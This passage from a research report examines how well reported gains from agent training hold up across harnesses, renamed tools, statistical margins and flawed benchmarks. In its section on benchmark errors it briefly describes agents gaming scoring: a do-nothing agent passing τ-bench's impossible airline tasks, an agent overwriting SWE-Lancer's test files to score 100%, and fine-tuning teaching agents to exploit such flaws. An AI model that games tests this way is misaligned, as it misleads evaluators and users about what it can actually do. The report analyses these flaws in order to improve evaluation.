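| GAIA | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentInstruct | 0.6 | 9.1 |

The mixture scores highest in every comparison, but it is also larger than the single collections, so quantity may explain some of its lead. The AgentBench result is also not held out, because the mixture includes AgentTuning's recordings from the same environment. The most informative row is GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, on which the untrained model scored 7.3%. Training on AgentInstruct alone reduced that score to nearly zero. The mixture's variety prevented this loss but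 added only 1.8 points, about three questions.

In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team measured transfer between harnesses more directly, training on recordings from six of them. More training data from one harness steadily improved results in that harness, but the gains carried over only weakly to others. Recordings from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands, while those from OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent. The Qwen Team attributes this asymmetry to OpenHands' specialisation in software tasks. All the tasks involved coding, so a change of subject can't explain the weak transfer.

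According to *Aligning to What?* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax first assumed that training with more tools would be enough to make a model work across interfaces. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when MiniMax put the model in a different harness. It then varied everything that can change in a run: the tools, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment and the tools' responses. MiniMax says the resulting model, M2, did better than expected in obscure harnesses, but gives no figures. Its later training system, described in *Forge* (2026), supports reinforcement learning with arbitrary harnesses.

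*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the most careful recent check by a developer. DeepSeek ran one checkpoint on the same coding and terminal tasks with the same settings and changed only the harness, including its prompt, tool definitions and rules for taking turns. Performance held up well. DeepSeek credits the variety of tool definitions and formats in its training data, which is plausible given the Qwen Team's findings. But a strong model might cope with new harnesses anyway, so confirming this explanation would require training a second model on the same tasks in a single format.

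### Practising for the renaming test

If an agent has trained on thousands of random names, a good score on a renaming test is partly the result of practice. Lin and colleagues show that Hammer's score drops much less than xLAM's when random strings replace the names in Seal-Tools, but they trained Hammer with the same kind of replacement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task.

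Changing tool names throughout training has some value because an agent can't memorise them and must learn to read them from the instructions. Users would want an agent to do this after an update renames its tools. The skill may not carry over to other interface changes, however. An agent might learn to copy whatever name appears beside the right description and still fail when the tools are regrouped.

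This objection does not apply to AgentRefine, which was not trained on renamed household commands. But it was not trained on the original commands either, and the untrained Llama's score was just as steady when the wording changed. AgentRefine's absolute score with the new wording is therefore better evidence than the absence of a drop.

A convincing test would change something that training held constant. A researcher could train three copies of one model: the first on the original recordings, the second on the same recordings with random names, and the third on recordings with both names and call formats varied. The researcher would then test each copy on the original interface, with new names, with regrouped tools, and in an unfamiliar environment. If the second copy beats the first only when the names change, it has learned to pass renaming tests. If it also does better with regrouped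 tools, its habit of reading the instructions extends to a change it wasn't trained on.

A broader version could use MiniMax's list of five things that can change. Developers could vary four of them in training, test the agent on changes to the fifth, and repeat this with a different one left out each time. For coding agents, they could train on five of the Qwen Team's six harnesses and test on the sixth.

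## How to read a reported gain

A reported gain usually compares an agent's scores before and after training, in the same environment and through the same interface. Six more scores would show far more clearly what the agent learned. Researchers can get them by testing both the trained and untrained agents in a held-in and a held-out environment, using the original interface and a rewritten one in each.

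### The comparison grid

The table covers all eight scores, with an untrained and a trained one in each row.

| Environment | Interface | What the untrained score shows | What a gain after training supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in | Original | what the model can already do in this set-up | The agent is better at these tasks through this interface. |
| Held-in | Rewritten | whether the new wording is harder for any model | The agent is better at these tasks even when the actions have other names. |
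| Held-out | Original | what the model can already do elsewhere | Some of what the agent learned carries over to other tasks and tools. |
| Held-out | Rewritten | whether the new wording is harder there | The carry-over does not depend on names that both environments share. |

A company that runs one system and never changes it needs only the first row. Researchers who describe their agent as better at using tools also need the second row. To support a claim about agents in general, researchers need to show a gain in several held-out environments, since a single one may happen to resemble the training environments.

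The last row is useful even though the agent has trained on neither version of that interface, because held-out environments often share wording with held-in ones. For example, the action name "search" may have helped Xi and colleagues' search-trained agent in the web shop. Running the trained and untrained agents in the shop with that action renamed would show whether the gain depends on the shared word.

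A gain that appears only with the original interface in a held-in environment is consistent with the agent having learned an interface shortcut. If a gain remains when the names change but disappears in other environments, the agent has probably learned facts about the training environment, such as where mugs usually are. The surviving share expresses the comparison of the first two rows as one number. These readings assume a fair baseline, so the untrained agent should first get the same practice with the reply format.

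### What a paper has to disclose

Readers can place a score in the grid only if they know how the researchers obtained it. They need the complete prompts, including any worked examples. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and then searched the logs for faults. One benchmark was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The few-shot agent in its official repository had test tasks among its examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded that agent.

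The parser matters just as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that a researcher found the fault by reading the runs in which one harness did much worse than another. A training paper should state whether a malformed reply ends the run, triggers a retry or gets replaced, and how many runs each agent lost to malformed replies.

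A paper should also report the limits on turns, tokens and time, and whether the harness lists the valid actions at every step, since listing them can by itself raise a score on household tasks by tens of points. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) stopped two of their three harnesses after 40 turns but could not set such a limit for the third. Depending on the model, 12% or 29% of the third harness's runs exceeded 40 turns.

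An agent's score can also depend on which provider serves the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, point out that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces don't accept tool names with spaces, such as "go to", while a model on a researcher's own server may accept them. One provider's content filter may also block a prompt that another accepts, which looks like a failure by the agent in the results.

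Readers need to know which environments and interfaces the training trajectories came from, who or what produced them, and how the developers filtered them. Without this information, they can't tell which environments are held-in. They also need to know how many checkpoints the developers compared and on which tasks, because choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result.

### Five points on 200 tasks

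If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% interval around its score extends roughly this far in each direction:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Test tasks | Example | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | AgentGym's weather tool | 22 |
| 50 | AgentBench's household | 14 |
| 100 | AgentGym's TextCraft | 10 |
| 200 | AgentGym's household | 7 |
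| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 4 |

The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin close to zero. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. One agent in the paper solved all 39 tasks, and its interval runs from 91% to 100%.

A gain is less certain than a single score because it is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. With two separate sets of 200 tasks and success rates near 50%, the margin for the difference is about 10 points. A reported 5-point gain could reflect anything from a 5-point loss to a 15-point improvement. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 770 tasks per agent.

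Researchers usually test both agents on the same tasks, however, and can get more out of the data by comparing them task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the trained agent solves and $c$ the number that only the untrained agent solves. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin is about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, don't affect the gain. The same 5 points can therefore be solid or doubtful:

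| Only the trained agent solves | Only the untrained agent solves | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 0 tasks | 5 points | 2 to 8 |
| 20 tasks | 10 tasks | 5 points | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| 40 tasks | 30 tasks | 5 points | −3 to 13 |

Two percentages aren't enough for this calculation, so a paper should publish the result of every task.

Some tasks switch sides merely because an agent passes them on one attempt and fails on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Running the whole test several times and averaging reduces this noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the gain to detect, each agent needs about

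$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives 1.5 points as a typical $\sigma$ for coding agents and 36 as the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain, which agrees with this formula. For a 2-point gain, the number is about 9, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also reports.

On 200 tasks instead of 500, $\sigma$ would be nearer 2.4 points if tasks vary independently, so a 5-point gain would need about four runs of each agent. Household agents may vary more or less than coding agents. Repeated runs make the result more certain only for these 200 tasks, and they don't show whether retraining with the same settings would produce an equally good agent.

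Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score can add about 5 points even if the model hasn't improved. If eight checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a 200-task test will average about 55%. In practice the effect is smaller, because the checkpoints tend to fail the same tasks.

### A household gain in the grid

Gu and colleagues report that fine-tuned agents typically achieve "clear improvements" on AgentGym's original interfaces. For Qwen3-8B in the household environment, the improvement is 5 points on 200 tasks. The intervals below treat the two scores in each row as independent, because the published tables don't show which tasks each agent solved.

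| Environment | Interface | Untrained | Trained | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (held-in) | Original | 46.0 | 51.0 | +5.0 | −5 to 15 |
| Household (held-in) | Synonyms | 47.0 | 36.5 | −10.5 | −20 to −1 |
| Household (held-in) | Symbols | 52.0 | 37.5 | −14.5 | −24 to −5 |
| Any held-out environment | Original or rewritten | not tested | not tested | unknown | unknown |

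The gain on the original interface may be due to chance, but the losses with new names probably aren't. The evidence is also stronger for the difference between the interfaces than for the gain. Renaming reduced the effect of training by 15.5 points with synonyms and 19.5 points with symbols, each with a margin of error of about 14 points.

This is one of 40 cases (four models in ten environments), and with that many, some differences will look significant by chance. But the other three models changed in the same direction in the household environment. With symbols, all four trained agents scored below their untrained versions, though Gemma 3 4B by only half a point.

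The held-out rows are empty because all ten AgentGym environments in the test also supplied training recordings. The closest substitute is a result from Fu and colleagues, who trained a Llama agent on AgentGym's recordings and found that it did worse on planning puzzles than Llama without that training. That result is weak evidence about Qwen3-8B, which is a different model.

The tables give one score per combination, so a second test run or a second training run might produce different results. They also don't show how many of the untrained agent's failures were formatting errors, which could have lowered the 46% baseline. A company that wants Qwen3-8B for this household, with these exact commands, can't tell from the published scores whether training is worth paying for. The task-by-task results might be enough to decide that without new runs.

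### Existing guidance on benchmarks

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out test data should differ from the training data. It distinguishes four levels of generality and counts how many of 17 agent benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or planned one.

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|
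| One fixed kind of problem | new examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

A flight-booking agent that breaks when the website changes its layout fails at the second level, and so does a household agent that can't handle "navigate to". The paper's main example is STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard with a score of 35.8%. Its developers wrote fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP adds a fixed ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. This was a sensible choice for developers who wanted to solve known tasks, but a company that picked STeP as the best general web agent would be disappointed.

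In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a checklist for judging whether an agent benchmark works. It covers whether a task is solvable only by an agent with the intended ability, whether the scoring identifies success correctly, and whether the developers report limitations, statistical significance and suitable baselines. The team applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the scoring in seven and with the reporting in all ten.

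Some benchmark errors are large. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any work. Errors can also lower scores. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

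Reinforcement fine-tuning on tasks with such flaws could teach an agent to exploit them, and renaming the actions wouldn't reveal it. For example, an agent that does nothing scores the same whatever the actions are called. The checklist's items on tasks and scoring don't include changing the interface, so a benchmark could pass all of them and still reward memorised names. A careful evaluation therefore needs to check the tasks and scoring and also test the agent with a changed interface.

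Zhu, Sun and colleagues want the field to adopt a single evaluation framework. Researchers would share one set of tasks, tools and frozen environments, run their models in a common harness such as the open-source smolagents, and use the same number of attempts and the same categories of failure. Benchmarks currently categorise failures differently. AgentBench records invalid formats and invalid actions, while τ-bench records wrong arguments and wrong decisions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a shared framework could favour conventional designs and that frozen environments are less realistic. They would standardise only what the evaluation needs and extend the framework as new kinds of agent appear.

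A single standard interface would make the untrained scores in different papers comparable, which they often aren't today. But every developer would then know which interface to train for, and a high score would again reflect both skill and familiarity with that interface. A framework with several interchangeable interfaces, some of them secret, would reduce that problem. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends that developers consider keeping test sets secret for similar reasons.

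### Leading models in several harnesses

Only the developer of a leading commercial model can fill in the whole grid, because nobody else has the version from before agent training. Outsiders can still run the finished model in several harnesses (called "scaffolds" in most of these studies). But harnesses differ in tools, prompts and limits as well as wording, so comparing them measures more than the model's familiarity with an interface.

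The largest difference comes from CORE-Bench, in which agents use a scientific paper's code to reproduce its results. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models on 39 tasks, each in three harnesses. The developer's own harness is Codex CLI for OpenAI's model and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The reasoning settings differ between some scores.

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
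|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9–97.4 | 84.6 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting, a gap far larger than chance would explain. The model could solve every task in at least one harness, but someone who had tested it only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it could reproduce just half of the papers.

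Familiarity with the developer's harness doesn't explain the whole table, since Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, which Anthropic didn't build. Invalid formats explain even less, because Nadgir and colleagues classified all 56 failures in these comparisons and found one format mismatch. The most common failure in CORE-Agent was computing the wrong quantity. The harness also changed how GPT-5.4 worked. It took 56% of its answers from images of figures in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading answers from figures often led to errors when the original code had failed to run.

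A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in only one of them.

Newer models can also be sensitive to the choice of harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple ReAct loop with two harnesses that plan first, on questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points on easier questions and 6 on harder ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

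The 28-point gap should be read with some caution. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct harness also had a different set of web tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which few people would do in practice.

Other comparisons found that the choice of harness had little effect. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three coding harnesses with nearly identical prompts, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, although one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. (Their breakdown of failures implies slightly different rates, with gaps of up to 10 points.) Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. For Qwen,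 the interval around one 2-point difference runs from −12 to 8.

METR compared harnesses by time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's simple ReAct harness. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions and rates them. Neither model did significantly better in its developer's harness. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

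This result is surprising because the companies have optimised these harnesses for their own models. METR suggests that the harnesses may be at a disadvantage in a test without a user because they were designed for interactive use. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. METR also notes that its versions of the two harnesses were still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5 made for coding, might have done better.

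Renaming the actions inside one harness isolates the effect of wording better than any of these comparisons. The newest model in the PIPE tests was GPT-5-mini, from 2025. In every AgentGym environment except the web shop, its average score with new names was between 4 points lower and 9 points higher than with the originals. In AgentBench's version of the web shop, it scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with symbols. So in most environments, new names did little or no harm to the scores of a fairly recent model without this trajectory training.

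### How many harnesses a ranking needs

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how far a ranking would hold up under other conditions. They use a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1. For ranking models with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

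Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across all tasks and harnesses. The term $\sigma_{IM}^2$ measures how much particular tasks suit particular models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much particular harnesses suit particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator that contains $n_i$, but not $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ equals $\sigma_M^2$, reliability with two harnesses cannot exceed $1/(1+\tfrac12) \approx 0.67$, however many tasks are used. Five harnesses would raise this limit to 0.83.

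Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness were very reliable, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.99. For models alone, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised them by at most about 0.10. The estimates for models alone are uncertain because the benchmarks from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* have only two or three harnesses each. However, the limit on improvement from adding tasks follows directly from the formula.

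A large test with one harness can show that training improved the agent's performance in that harness. Showing that the model has improved more generally requires testing it in more harnesses, no matter how many tasks the test includes.

### Underrating the comparison model

Training papers often compare a small fine-tuned agent with a leading commercial model that was never trained in the test harness. If the harness suits the commercial model badly, that model scores below its ability, which exaggerates the small agent's lead. GPT-5.4's 51.3% in CORE-Agent shows how much a poorly suited harness can lower even a strong model's score.

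Something as minor as contradictory instructions can inflate a reported gain. AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, tells the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that one harness also told the agent to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scoring treated the explanation as a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on successful runs could teach a small agent which instruction to follow, and it could then outscore an agent that is better at research.

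On the same leaderboard, the best harness depended on the model. In a test on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using only one of these harnesses would therefore have favoured one company's models.

A fair comparison tests the commercial model in at least two harnesses, including one known to suit it, and reports both scores. The lower score may still be the relevant one for a company that can only use the test harness. But researchers should write that a 7-billion-parameter agent outperforms a leading model at shopping or household tasks only if the agent also beats that model's higher score.
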